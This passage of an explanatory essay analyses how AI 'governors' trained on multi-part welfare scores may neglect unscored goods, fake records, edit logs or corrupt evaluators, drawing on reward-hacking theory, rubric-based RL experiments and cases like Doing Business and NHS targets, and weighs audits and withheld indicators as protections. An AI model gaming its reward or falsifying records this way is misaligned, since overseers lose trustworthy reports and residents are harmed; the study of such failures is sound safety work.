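The winning rule mostly rewarded players for the fraction of their coins they gave, which helped those who started with little, but it returned almost nothing to anyone who gave less than about half. In the most unequal games, it won only 47.4% against the third rival, which was not a reliable difference.

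A version trained on simulated players who maximised their own returns did worse. In unequal games it paid mainly the three poorer players, and the richer player stopped contributing, which left everyone with less. People preferred the original by 57.2%, so modelling real human behaviour mattered, at least in this game.

Majority voting can still sacrifice a minority. Koster and colleagues acknowledge this "tyranny of the majority" and suggest adding protections to the training objective, much as laws protect minorities. They consider the problem less acute in their game because the disadvantaged players outnumbered the advantaged one. In a real town the disadvantaged may be a minority, such as wheelchair users who want ramps that most voters don't need. The votes also reflected how well players had done more than what they thought was fair, since the best predictor of a player's vote was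 how much they had received relative to their starting coins.

In *Deep mechanism design* (2025), Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues review this line of work, to which several of them contributed. A later version began with a random rule and improved it over about seven rounds of human votes, with no rival rules from researchers. Tacchetti and colleagues warn that researchers still decide whom to sample and how to count the votes, that people who know their votes will train a system may vote strategically, and that voting alone leaves out deliberation, institutions and representative leadership. Koster and colleagues say their results don't support "AI government". The experiment shows that an AI can find a popular rule for a half-hour game with small stakes, but not whether people would endorse such a rule for their taxes.

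### One index for each school of ethics

Fleurbaey proposes a separate index for each school of ethics because he doubts that a pluralist society can agree on a single index. He excludes self-contradictory views and those that rest on principles such as racism or sexism. The table shows simple versions of the four indexes he describes.

| School | What counts for each person | How to combine people |
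|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian or prioritarian | Living conditions, possibly weighted by the person's own values | Look at the worst-off, or give them extra weight |
| Libertarian | Income after tax as a share of market income | Look at those who keep the smallest share |
| Meritocratic | The average outcome of people with the same family background and origins | Give extra weight to groups with the worst prospects |
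| Utilitarian | Life satisfaction | Add it up or average it |

Suppose a governor taxes high earners to build clinics in poor districts. The egalitarian index will probably rise and the libertarian one will fall. The meritocratic index will rise if the clinics improve the prospects of children born in those districts, and the utilitarian one will rise if patients gain more satisfaction than taxpayers lose. If all four indices are published, residents can see what they disagree about, which they couldn't do from a single compromise score.

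Choosing which schools of thought to include also sets weights. All four indices describe how individuals fare, so none would change after an unfair trial that left everyone's income and satisfaction the same. Fleurbaey concedes that fitting libertarianism into this framework is debatable, since libertarians often care more about how people acquire things than about who ends up with what. He also objects to using the capability approach as the overall framework, because it belongs to only one school. An evaluator who starts from Sen's ideas should therefore publish at least one index that Sen's critics would accept.

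When the indices disagree, averaging them would require weighting the schools, which is the original problem. The evaluator should first use the dashboards to check whether the disagreement comes from principles or from a fault in the data. If it comes from principles, a researcher who is only comparing governors can just publish all four rankings. Deploying a governor requires a choice, and the residents' elected representatives should make it, since they can be voted out if they choose badly. They would have good reason to reject a governor that does much worse than the existing government on any of the four indices, because people who hold the view behind that index will have to live under that governor too.

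## What optimisation does to a score with many parts

Residents choose weights with familiar kinds of town in mind, but a governor trained on the resulting score may run a town in ways nobody has tried. Adding parts to the score prevents some of the failures this causes and can make others worse.

### Four ways a measure fails as a target

Goodhart's law comes from a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, in which the economist Charles Goodhart warned that statistical patterns usually break down when policymakers try to use them for control. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, credits Campbell with noticing the problem first and independently. Campbell's similar law adds that using an indicator for control corrupts whatever it was meant to monitor. When China's leaders graded local officials on the number of petitions, the count became less accurate and officials treated petitioners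 worse.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms behind the law. The mildest, called regressional, comes from noise and affects every inexact measure. Suppose an evaluator tests a hundred governors and picks the one whose residents report the highest satisfaction. The winner is probably good, but probably also had a lucky survey sample. It is still the right choice, but if true quality and survey errors both follow bell curves, and quality has four times the variance of the errors, its true lead over the average will be about 80% of its measured lead.

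Extremal failure happens when optimisation pushes a measure beyond the range in which anyone has checked it. Among ordinary towns, those with less crime may have healthier and freer residents, but a town may have no crime at all because its governor has confined everybody indoors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares regressional failure to interpolation and extremal failure to extrapolation. It describes extremal failure as harder to anticipate, because behaviour can change sharply as a system becomes more powerful.

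In causal failure, the governor changes the measure without affecting the goal. Households with savings accounts tend to eat better, because a decent income leads to both. A governor that opens an empty account for every household raises the number of accounts without improving anyone's diet.

Adversarial failure needs a second party with its own aims. In the standard story, which may not be true, British authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding them. An AI governor that pays landlords for each homeless family they house could lead some landlords to evict families and house them again. Landlords may game the governor's measures in this way while the governor games the measures used to evaluate it.

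Manheim and Garrabrant work with a single measure and mention only in a footnote that several measures behave similarly. Economists had already studied what happens when someone has several tasks and a reward covers only some of them.

### Effort follows the reward

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts with a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected the teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drop whatever the tests didn't cover, such as curiosity and creative thinking.

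In the model that Holmstrom and Milgrom use for most of their results, a worker divides effort among several tasks, and how burdensome the work is depends only on the total. The worker doesn't mind a moderate amount of work, so on a fixed wage they will do that much and divide it as the employer asks. If the employer then offers a bonus for one task, an hour on that task pays more than an hour on any other, so the worker moves every hour to it unless the other tasks bring some reward of their own.

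In their clearest result, a client hires a builder and can measure whether the work finishes on time but not how much care the builder takes, and the job is worthless without care. The best contract then pays no bonus for finishing on time, even if the builder is happy to take financial risks. A bonus would lead the builder to put all the effort into speed, making the job worthless, whereas a builder on a fixed wage divides the effort as the client wishes. Bonuses work better when the tasks support each other, for instance if teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach reasoning.

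Training a governor on a score is like offering it a very large bonus. Giving it instructions and never training it on the results is like paying it a fixed wage. The second approach works only if the governor follows instructions without being rewarded for it. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that salaried workers do this, but an evaluator would have to test whether an AI system does.

### Twelve units and four goods

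An invented example shows how much a broader score helps. A governor divides twelve units of spending among order, food, health and a say in public life. True welfare is the sum of the square roots of the four amounts, so each extra unit spent on a good adds less than the one before. The governor maximises only its score, the sum of the square roots of the amounts spent on the goods the evaluator measures.

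| Goods in the score | Spending on order, food, health, a say | True welfare | Share of the best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | 12, 0, 0, 0 | 3.46 | 50% |
| Order and food | 6, 6, 0, 0 | 4.90 | 71% |
| Order, food and health | 4, 4, 4, 0 | 6.00 | 87% |
| All four | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 6.93 | 100% |

Each good added to the score raises welfare, though by less each time. Optimising the three-good score leaves residents with no say, yet welfare is only 13% below the best, because in this formula extra food, health and order partly make up for the loss.

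Breadth doesn't help if the missing good is essential. Suppose the fourth good is clean water, and true welfare is the geometric mean of the four amounts, which is zero whenever one of them is zero. Balanced spending then gives a welfare of 3, while maximising the three-good score gives zero, as does maximising order alone. The builder's contract has the same structure, since no amount of speed makes up for a complete lack of care. An evaluator who can't measure everything should therefore start with the goods that people can't do without.

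### What happens to the goods left out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a general version of this result in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, people value several attributes of the world and always prefer more of each, but resources are limited, so the attributes eventually compete. A system receives an objective that includes only some of the attributes and keeps improving the world, as measured by that objective, for as long as it can.

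If this process settles, every unmentioned attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above that value, the system could lower it slightly to raise a mentioned one, so the process would not have settled.

A second theorem gives two conditions under which the damage has no limit. The first is that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, which is typical when gains diminish or costs rise. The second is that at least one attribute the objective leaves out can fall very low. If both hold, optimising any incomplete objective eventually pushes welfare below any given level.

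The twelve-unit example is milder because spending on giving people a say can't fall below zero. A real governor could go further by selling a clinic to pay for food, draining the groundwater for this year's harvest, or jailing its critics to keep order.

Welfare often rises before it falls, which makes early results misleading. Suppose the governor takes over from a government that spent nine units on order and one on each of the other goods, for a welfare of 6.0. The governor's score covers order, food and health. It first evens out spending on those three at 3.67 units each, which raises welfare to 6.74. Then it moves the last unit from residents' say to the three scored goods, which raises its score from 5.74 to 6.0 but returns welfare to 6.0. An evaluator who checked between these steps would have seen only the improvement. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can avoid such losses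 if the system leaves alone the attributes its objective omits, or if they revise the objective often enough as conditions change.

These results assume that the system responds to nothing except its objective. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, relax that assumption in a model based on Holmstrom and Milgrom's. The weight that actually guides the system's spending on a good is

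good in the score: λ × its weight in the score + (1 − λ) × its true weight

good left out: (1 − λ) × its true weight

Here λ runs from 0, for a system that pursues people's welfare regardless of its score, to 1, for one that pursues only the score. Wang and Huang prove that for any λ strictly between 0 and 1, a good that the score omits gets less than it should, provided the ideal allocation gives it something.

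For the twelve units, with all weights equal to 1, the formula gives a welfare of 6.73 with the three-good score and 6.55 with a score on order alone when λ is 0.5. Even the score on order alone gives more welfare when the governor half pursues welfare (λ = 0.5) than the three-good score does when the governor pursues only its score (λ = 1). Wang and Huang describe better coverage and better internal aims as complements, but in this example they are closer to substitutes, because widening the score from one good to three adds 2.54 to welfare when λ is 1 but only 0.18 when it is 0.5.

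Coverage also shrinks as a governor gains powers, because powers interact. A governor that sets rents and runs the news feed can raise rents and keep the protests out of the news. Five powers make 10 pairs, and 20 make 190. Wang and Huang conclude that the share of what matters that the score covers falls towards zero unless spending on evaluation grows with the square of the number of powers. They assume that a fixed fraction of the pairs interact, which may be too pessimistic for powers that have little to do with each other. Still, a score that was adequate for a housing governor should not be reused for one that also controls the police.

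A single overall score can depend on many goods, as the sum of square roots does, and the distortion comes from the goods that don't affect the score. Wang and Huang go too far when they add that a single score can't solve the problem because it gives the system only one dimension of feedback.

### When a proxy is safe to optimise

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when it is safe to optimise an incomplete measure, or proxy. They call a proxy hackable if one policy, meaning a complete way of behaving, can score higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true goal. If no such pair of policies exists, raising the proxy can never lower true value.

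Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which all matter equally. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it favours cleaning the attic alone over cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, because the kitchen matters no more than either of the rooms counted.

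That safety disappears once the robot can do things by degrees. Suppose one robot cleans only the attic, every day, and another cleans the kitchen every day and the attic nine days in ten. The two-room proxy gives the first robot 1 and the second 0.9, although their true values are 1 and 1.9. Skalse and colleagues prove that when a system can choose from all policies, including those that mix actions at random, a proxy that isn't constant is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true goal does. Limiting the choice to policies that already score well doesn't help. A governor that can divide its budget in any proportion is in this position, so no score that leaves out something people value is completely safe for it.

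For a finite list of policies, by contrast, some useful incomplete proxy always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this slightly by requiring that the policies not all lie on one line, as they would if each were a blend of the same two. This is one reason a score can be good enough to compare twenty finished governors but still be dangerous in training, which searches among endless variations. However, the theorem guarantees only that a safe proxy exists, and an evaluator may not have found it.

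The same work proves a similar result for errors in a simulator. If actions lead to different results in a simulated town than in the real one, then a rich enough set of policies will almost always contain two that the simulator ranks in the wrong order. Here, even limiting the choice to a finite list of policies gives no general guarantee against this. A governor trained in simulation is therefore exposed to errors in both the score and the simulated town, and correcting the score would remove only the first. The risk is smaller when planning only a short way ahead, because the errors have less time to build up.

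A hackable proxy may still do no harm. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict", because a system may never find the policies on which the proxy goes wrong. Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a definition that *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes as less strict. Their proxy correlates with the true goal under some existing policy, and optimising it counts as hacking only if people end up worse off than under that policy. By this standard, the governor that took over from the order-heavy government didn't hack its score, because welfare ended at the same level as it started.

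Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, use this definition to work out the worst case. If the proxy has a correlation of *r* with the true goal under the existing policy, then

true gain ≥ r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × departure

Both gains are in standard deviations. Departure measures how much the new policy's mix of situations and actions differs from the old one's, after an allowance for the proxy gain. Before the formula guarantees any benefit, the proxy has to rise by at least 0.48 for each unit of departure if the correlation is 0.9, and by at least 1.33 if it is 0.6.

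The guarantee covers only situations and actions that occur under the existing policy, because a correlation contains no information about anything else. A score might track welfare closely across every government in history and still be worthless for judging a governor that talks privately with each resident every day.

### How the errors behave under pressure

Another line of theory treats the measure as the goal plus an error. In this model, the effect of stronger selection for high scores on the goal depends mostly on how often enormous errors occur. Height has a thin tail, because nobody is ten times as tall as average, while wealth has a heavy tail, because some people are thousands of times richer than average.

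Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, distinguish several outcomes of optimising a measure. If the goal and the measure's errors both follow bell curves, and the goal varies more, the measure and the goal become almost uncorrelated among the very top scores, yet the goal keeps rising. They call this benign. If the errors have a heavy tail and the goal doesn't, the top scores consist mostly of error, and further optimisation eventually stops helping. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), optimisation remains useful when the goal has the heavier tail.

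The worst outcome in Majka and El-Mhamdi's analysis occurs when heavy-tailed errors are largest where the goal is lowest. In one version of their example, doubling an already high score threshold cuts the expected value of the goal to a quarter of what it was. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) earlier found that errors with a heavy enough tail can make the goal and the measure negatively correlated among the top scores, even in a very simple model.

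For AI governors, the difference between accidental and deliberate error matters most. Sampling error in a survey of thousands of residents has a thin tail, so selecting governors by their survey results is fairly safe. Errors in a log that the governor can edit have no natural limit. The governors whose residents are doing worst also have the most to gain from editing the log, which is close to the worst case in the theory.

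Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest that combining several proxies might weaken the effect but leave the question open. Combining them does help when the errors are ordinary noise. Suppose each indicator's error has the same variance as the true differences between governors. With one indicator, about half of a winner's measured lead is real. With the average of four indicators whose errors are independent, 80% is real. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, four indicators raise the figure to only 62%, and adding more cannot raise it above 67%. Ten indicators from one statistics office may therefore be less useful than three from unrelated organisations.

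### When the governor can fake a good

So far the governor has neglected goods but hasn't lied about them. Now suppose the score covers order, food and health, and each unit the governor spends on health buys either one unit of real care or two units that exist only in the records. The result depends on how the score combines the three measures.

| Rule for the score | Spending on order, food, faking health | Score | True welfare |
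|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum of the measures | 0, 0, 12 | 24 | 0 |
| Sum of square roots | 3, 3, 6 | 6.93 | 3.46 |
| Lowest of the three measures | 4.8, 4.8, 2.4 | 4.8 | 4.38 |

Under the plain sum, a unit of fake health adds twice as much to the score as a unit of anything real, so the governor provides nothing real. The minimum rule forces it to keep all three measures equal, so most of the budget still goes to food and order. The sum of square roots falls between the two. Its score of 6.93 happens to equal the highest welfare the town could reach, but actual welfare is half that.

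No one receives health care in any of the three cases. The minimum rule limits how far the faking spreads, but it doesn't remove the incentive to fake. A governor that responds only to its score will fake any good that takes fewer resources to fake than to provide.

Making faking more expensive can lower welfare if faking still costs less than real care. Under the minimum rule, raising the cost of faking from half to nine-tenths of the cost of real care lowers welfare from 4.38 to 4.07, because the governor still fakes and spends more of the budget doing so. Once faking costs more than real care, the governor switches to real care and welfare rises to 6.0. The cost of faking can include the expected penalty for being caught, so an audit too weak to change the governor's choice may be worse than none in the short run.

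### Four conditions

A score with several parts resists optimisation pressure to the extent that it meets four conditions. It covers every good that people can't do without, the errors in its measures are independent, a high value on one measure can't make up for a very low value on another, and each good is harder to fake than to provide.

Meeting one condition doesn't make up for failing another. The minimum rule in the last example limits substitution as strictly as possible, but residents still get no health care, because faking it is easy, and no say, because the score doesn't measure it. None of the eleven indicators in *Emergence World* measured how close its agents were to running out of energy.

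Some of the conditions also tend to fail together. A governor that gains control of the statistics office can bias every error in its favour, and faking then takes almost no effort. Wang and Huang conjecture that a system that becomes capable enough will gain more by making the evaluation less accurate than by doing better work. They haven't fully proved this, and it depends on assumptions about how easily the system can interfere with the evaluation. If they are right, a score that meets the conditions for today's governors may not meet them for later ones.

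### Do more indicators create more openings?

Critics of broad scores argue that every added indicator gives a governor another thing to game. They also argue that with thirty indicators nobody is clearly responsible for any of them, since a governor that fails on one can always point to another that rose.

*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) gives theoretical support for the first argument, and its result holds even when the measure isn't flawed. Suppose a governor earns one point for repairing a family's home and one point for sending the family a progress report, and has time for only one. Repairs succeed nine times in ten, while reports always go out, so repairs earn 0.9 points on average and reports earn 1. Li and colleagues prove that, in an idealised version of a common training method, the system ends up sending only reports, even if it mostly did repairs at first.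 The same holds for any rule that treats the two rewards alike and gives credit for either on its own. Whether this is harmful depends on what repairs and reports are really worth. If they were worth the same, the governor would be right to send reports.

Their remedy is to count the easier reward only when the system has also earned the main one, so that a report scores nothing unless the home is repaired. They tested this by training a language model to give correct, short answers to maths problems. The model solved 22% of the problems within four attempts when the two rewards were added together, and 58% when brevity counted only for correct answers. Giving brevity less weight delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it.

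The twelve-unit example directly tests the critics' argument. The table shows true welfare under each rule when the governor can fake only health, using half the resources it would take to improve it.

| Goods in the score | Plain sum | Sum of square roots | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | 3.46 | 3.46 | 3.46 |
| Order and health | 0 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| Order and food | 3.46 to 4.90 | 4.90 | 4.90 |
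| Order, food and health | 0 | 3.46 | 4.38 |

The critics are right that adding health to a score on order makes people worse off. This happens under all three rules, because the governor fakes health with money that would otherwise have bought something real. Adding food, which the governor can't fake, helps under two of the rules and does no harm under the third, where the governor has no reason to prefer one split of the money to another. Adding both goods to order is disastrous under the plain sum, makes no difference under the sum of square roots, and helps under the minimum. The number of indicators matters less than whether each one costs less to satisfy honestly than to fake, and how the score combines them.

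An evaluator should therefore remove an easily faked indicator from the reward until it becomes hard to fake. In the example, residents lose nothing from this, since they get no health care either way. In practice, the evaluator should keep measuring the indicator for other purposes, because a governor with no reason to fake a figure is more likely to leave it accurate.

The complaint about responsibility applies more to combined scores than to long lists. Under the plain sum, a total of 24 does not show that anything is wrong. The separate figures of 0 for order, 0 for food and 24 for health show immediately where the governor has failed, even though the health figure is false.

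Another answer, from Holmstrom and Milgrom, is to divide the work. They find that an employer should make a single agent responsible for each task, and should put the easily measured tasks in one job and the others in another. In the twelve-unit example without faking, suppose the scored governor receives nine units for order, food and health, and a separate body with fixed instructions and no score spends the other three on giving residents a say. The governor then spends three units on each of its goods, and welfare reaches the full 6.93, although nobody has measured whether residents have a say.

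This works only if someone already knows that giving people a say should get a quarter of the budget, and if the second body does its job without a reward. The scored governor must also be unable to undo the second body's work. A governor that controls the police could use them to empty the public meetings without touching the meetings' budget.

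## Evidence on gaming, and how to protect the score

In theory, a governor trained on a score neglects what the score omits and fakes what is easy to fake. Institutions judged on scores with many parts have done both, and so have language models trained on long lists of criteria. There is also some evidence about which protections work.

### The World Bank's business ranking

Doing Business was an annual World Bank report that ranked countries by how easy their regulations made it to start and run a company. In October 2017 the finished draft put China 85th, seven places lower than the year before, while the Bank was asking its member countries for more capital. According to an inquiry by outside lawyers, Machen, Jones and colleagues' *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (2021), aides to the Bank's president asked how China would rank if the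 team added Hong Kong's data to China's. It would have ranked 70th, but the Bank's leadership dropped the idea for political reasons. Another option, using only the better-scoring of China's two surveyed cities, would have lifted rival countries as well.

The report's managers then looked for data points that were open to "reasonable question" and that they could change with the least damage to other countries' figures. They changed three, which covered starting a business, legal rights in lending, and paying taxes. China's score rose by nearly one point, which returned it to 78th, its rank the year before. Machen and colleagues attribute the changes to pressure from the president's aides and from Kristalina Georgieva, the Bank's chief executive at the time. *World Bank Staff Boosted China and Saudi Arabia Rankings* quotes her statement that she disagrees "fundamentally" with the findings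 about her role.

Two years later, staff checked Jordan's data, found them correct, and then raised Saudi Arabia's score so that it would replace Jordan as the most improved country. They also left out three reforms in Azerbaijan, and the changes lowered its score by nearly two points. Meanwhile, the Bank was selling governments advice on improving their results. The World Bank (2021) ended the report on 16 September 2021.

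Having many indicators did little to protect this index. It gave the managers many judgement calls to choose from, and countries' scores were so close together that three small changes moved China seven places. A panel of economists (Alfaro, Auerbach and colleagues, 2021, *Doing Business*) reviewed the index separately and learned of "multiple cases" in which the governments being scored had also pressured the lawyers and accountants who supplied the data, according to *External review finds deeper rot in World Bank Doing Business rankings*. The panel wanted the Bank to drop the overall rating, stop selling advice and measure what happens in practice as well as the written law, according to Bloomberg's *World Bank Was Advised to Overhaul Report Ranking Nations* (2021).

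The replacement, Business Ready, follows much of that advice. The World Bank's *General Methodology* describes ten topics, each scored on regulation, public services and efficiency, with data from experts and surveys of firms. The Bank publishes the detailed data so that outsiders can recalculate the scores. Lawder reported in *World Bank launches new business climate survey* that the first edition covered 50 economies and had a different leader in each of three categories. The World Bank's *Business Ready 2025* covers 101. Open data make an altered figure easier to spot, but they don't stop a government from pressuring the experts. A large sample of firms would be harder to influence.

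### University rankings

U.S. News ranks American universities mostly on figures that the universities supply. Columbia University rose from 18th in 1988 to joint second in the 2022 edition. In *An Investigation of the Facts Behind Columbia's U.S. News Ranking*, Thaddeus (2022), a mathematics professor at Columbia, compared the university's figures with other records.

| Measure | Weight in the ranking | Columbia's figure | Thaddeus's figure |
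|---|---|---|---|
| Classes with under 20 students | part of 8% | 82.5% | 62.7% to 66.9% |
| Classes with 50 or more | part of the same 8% | 8.9% | 10.6% to 12.4% |
| Full-time faculty with a doctorate or equivalent | 3% | 100% | at most 96% |
| Faculty who are full-time | 1% | 96.5% | 74.1% |

The class sizes came from Columbia's online course directory, and the 74.1% came from numbers Columbia had filed with the government. Columbia later admitted misreporting class sizes and degrees, and fell to 18th, as BestColleges' *Columbia Drops to No. 18 in Latest College Ranking* reported. Columbia later settled a lawsuit covering about 22,000 students while denying wrongdoing, according to Reuters reporter Stempel.

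U.S. News kept its weights for different class sizes secret, perhaps to discourage gaming, but anyone could guess that smaller classes scored better. Spreading the score over many measures didn't help either, because a figure worth 1% of the total attracts little scrutiny, and several such figures together can still move a school near the top up a few places.

Other universities appear to have changed what they do instead of what they report. *Gaming the Metrics?* examines 18 universities in India, Lebanon, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates whose publications grew by up to 965%. Their researchers were also much less often the first or corresponding author, the positions that usually go to whoever led the work. Global rankings reward publications and citations, so a university can gain by adding its name to other people's papers. The study's evidence for this is patterns in the data,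 which do not prove intent.

### Hospital targets in England

From 2001, the English health service gave each of its organisations, such as hospitals and ambulance services, a yearly rating of zero to three stars based on about 50 targets. Managers with poor results risked losing their jobs. In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) compared the reported results with audits, inspections and patient surveys.

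The official gains were large. In 2002, 23% of patients spent more than four hours in an emergency department, and by the spring of 2004 only 5.3% did. In March 2003 almost nobody in England had waited over a year for a planned admission, compared with 10% of those waiting in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland, none of which had star ratings.

Official figures for 2004/05 showed that 96% of patients were seen within four hours, but only 77% of surveyed patients reported waiting that little. The survey figure had been 69% two years earlier, so waits probably got shorter, though not by as much as the official figures implied. Some hospitals kept patients outside in ambulances until staff could see them within the four-hour limit. Ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening calls within eight minutes, and inspectors found that a third of the services had "corrected"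 slower times to under eight minutes.

The worst recorded harm occurred at a hospital that met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which none of the fifty targets covered. As a result, 25 patients lost their sight over two years. Researchers also found no relationship between a hospital's star rating and the quality of its intensive care.

Bevan and Hood concluded that nobody knew how much of the improvement was real. Three years later, Bevan argued in *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?* (2009) that the targets had improved care. The writer Nicholas Timmins, quoted in an LSE profile of Bevan's work, has "no doubt" that they cut waiting times. These views are compatible because a target can produce a real gain in what it measures, an exaggerated report of that gain, and damage elsewhere.

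### Averaging several judges

AI developers often train a language model against a reward model, a second model that predicts how much people would like each answer. The language model learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes. One remedy is to combine several reward models into an ensemble. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that ensembles reduced this exploitation, but several tricks still worked.

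*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives a bound on the damage that shrinks with the square root of the number of reward models, provided their errors are independent and average out to zero. Four times as many models therefore halve the bound. If the models share a bias, adding more only makes the trained model converge more closely on that bias. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), several evaluators judged answers to school maths problems. The reward rose more smoothly than with one evaluator, but late in training it kept rising while the share of correct answers fell.

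### Training on long lists of criteria

More recent work uses rubrics, which are lists of criteria written for each question. A language model marks whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. This is perhaps the reward in AI training most similar to a flourishing score with many indicators.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model on medical and science questions, using either a weak or a strong grader to supply the reward. A panel of three leading models that played no part in training checked the results. At regular intervals, the researchers took the criteria for which the trained model had just begun to earn credit and measured the share of these credits that all three panel members rejected. With the weak grader, this share rose during training from 39%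 to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

Even an accurate grader could not make up for a poor rubric. In the medical run with the strong grader, the models on the judging panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they judged without one. On a seven-point scale, the answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain and under 9% to things it should avoid, so the model learned to write long answers that mentioned everything. A flourishing score could go wrong in the same way if it counted clinics opened and meals served but gave little weight to what a governor must not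 do.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tested whether rotating the criteria helps. They left out a random 30% or 50% of the criteria each time the model updated. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge from a different company than the training grader scored the model's answers on separate benchmarks. With a fixed rubric in science, the stronger judge's score peaked at 67.5% and then fell by about 22 points, although the model was earning nearly full marks in training. With half the criteria left out each time, it fell by 16.4 points. Averaged over the last third of training, rotation raised the largest model's score by 7 points in science and 2 in medicine, but made no difference for the smallest model in medicine. Rotation slowed the decline but did not stop it, and it hardly changed the peak score.

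*Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (October 2026) describes runs in which the total reward rises while scores on its separate dimensions diverge, and proposes balancing the dimensions during training. In one run in *OPD Before RL* (October 2026), answers were graded in groups of eight per question, and in 41.2% of groups all eight received full marks, so the rubric could no longer distinguish between them. Some answers had earned credit by claiming to be correct, and scores fell when the researchers told the grader to ignore such claims and quote its evidence.

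The strong grader was the most effective remedy in these experiments. Li and colleagues made a secondary reward, for brevity, depend on the main one, for correctness. This also worked well on maths problems, where a correct answer is easy to verify.

### From chat models to governors

These experiments involve models of modest size that write one answer at a time, and the independent judges are language models that may share blind spots with the graders. The papers by Mahmoud and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues also share an author, and both teams work largely at the company Scale AI. The size of the gaps is therefore a poor guide to how far a governor's score would drift from its residents' welfare. The general pattern, in which the score and independent judgement improve together and then diverge, is better supported. It appeared in two subjects and at several model sizes, and the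 theory of proxies predicts it.

An AI governing a real town would have fewer chances to learn to game its score than the models in these experiments, which learned from thousands of graded answers, because a town has only one budget a year. Training the governor in simulation would remove that limit.

A governor is more dangerous in another respect, because a chat model can flatter its grader but can't edit the grader's records, while a governor may run the land registry, the clinics and the police. Ministries and hospital managers run such services too, so evidence from them is a better guide to what a governor could falsify. That evidence is limited, though, because managers have consciences, colleagues who may report them and careers to lose, and an evaluator can't assume that any of these would restrain an AI system.

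### Choosing protections

Independent data should come first, because most other protections fail if the governor can write its own figures. Columbia's filings with the government and the survey of emergency patients were useful because they were collected separately from the scored figures. Collecting data twice costs more, and residents lose some privacy when they have to answer another organisation's questions. Doing Business shows that independence from the governed territory is not enough, since its data came from outside China's government but the pressure came through the index's own leadership. A body that scores AI governors should therefore not sell advice to their developers or depend on them for funding. Machen and colleagues recommended written procedures, outside audits, and keeping rankings within the team until they are final.

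Random audits test whether records match reality. Suppose 5% of a governor's housing records are false. An auditor who visits 60 homes at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one false record, whether the town has a thousand homes or a million. Deterring false records is harder than detecting them. If a false record gains the governor one point and auditors catch one in ten, the penalty for each one caught has to exceed nine points for the governor to lose by faking on average. A penalty that heavy would also fall on honest mistakes. When English auditors visited 41 hospital organisations, 19 had errors in at least one waiting-list figure, but the auditors found deliberate misreporting at only three.

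An evaluator can use indicators withheld from the governor to tell real gains from apparent ones. Bevan and Hood show why this matters with the case of Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who killed at least 215 patients between 1975 and 1998. A later inquiry found that statistical monitoring of deaths would have identified him in 1988. But he seems to have been able to stop killing when he thought he was under suspicion, so he could probably have kept the number of deaths below any threshold he knew about.

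The evaluator has to keep secret which measurement it will take, since hiding only the weights did little to protect the U.S. News rankings. A governor may still guess that someone will check whether children are hungry, but the guess does no harm if the governor responds by feeding them. The best indicators to withhold are therefore those that are hard to improve except honestly. Withheld indicators also become less effective with use, since each time a developer discards a version of the governor because of a withheld result, a little information about the indicator leaks into the remaining versions.

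Rotating the indicators makes it risky for a governor to rely on a trick that satisfies only one of them. The experiments suggest a modest benefit, but rotation also adds noise, because scores based on different indicators are not comparable. Yang and colleagues dealt with this by scoring all answers to the same question on the same subset of criteria. They also found it better to drop similar criteria together. If three indicators all measure tidy paperwork and the evaluator drops each independently with a probability of one half, a governor can still earn points for tidy paperwork seven times in eight.

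Floors stop a governor from offsetting a serious failure with gains elsewhere. They also concentrate the incentive to cheat at a single threshold, as the eight-minute limit did for ambulances. The data used to check floors therefore need the strongest protection of any data in the score.

Capping the reward for further gains removes the incentive to push any indicator to an extreme, where nobody has checked what it means. But it also gives the governor no reason to do better than the cap. English ambulance services aimed to meet their 75% target but not exceed it, and some allegedly met it by moving depots from the countryside into towns. A reward that flattens out gradually causes less crowding of results around the target than one that stops at a threshold. A cap also doesn't always limit the pressure to raise the score. The training method in the rubric experiments rescales the differences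 between answers to the same question, so trivial differences can still drive learning when almost every answer is near the maximum.

The strictest protection is to use the flourishing score to judge governors and never to train them. Choosing among governors by their scores encourages gaming only mildly, so evaluators can trust the score for longer. The major drawback is that developers lose the most direct way to train a governor to promote flourishing and have to train it on something else, such as following instructions or imitating good administrators. They also can't test hundreds of versions and keep the one that scores highest, because that would amount to training on the score.

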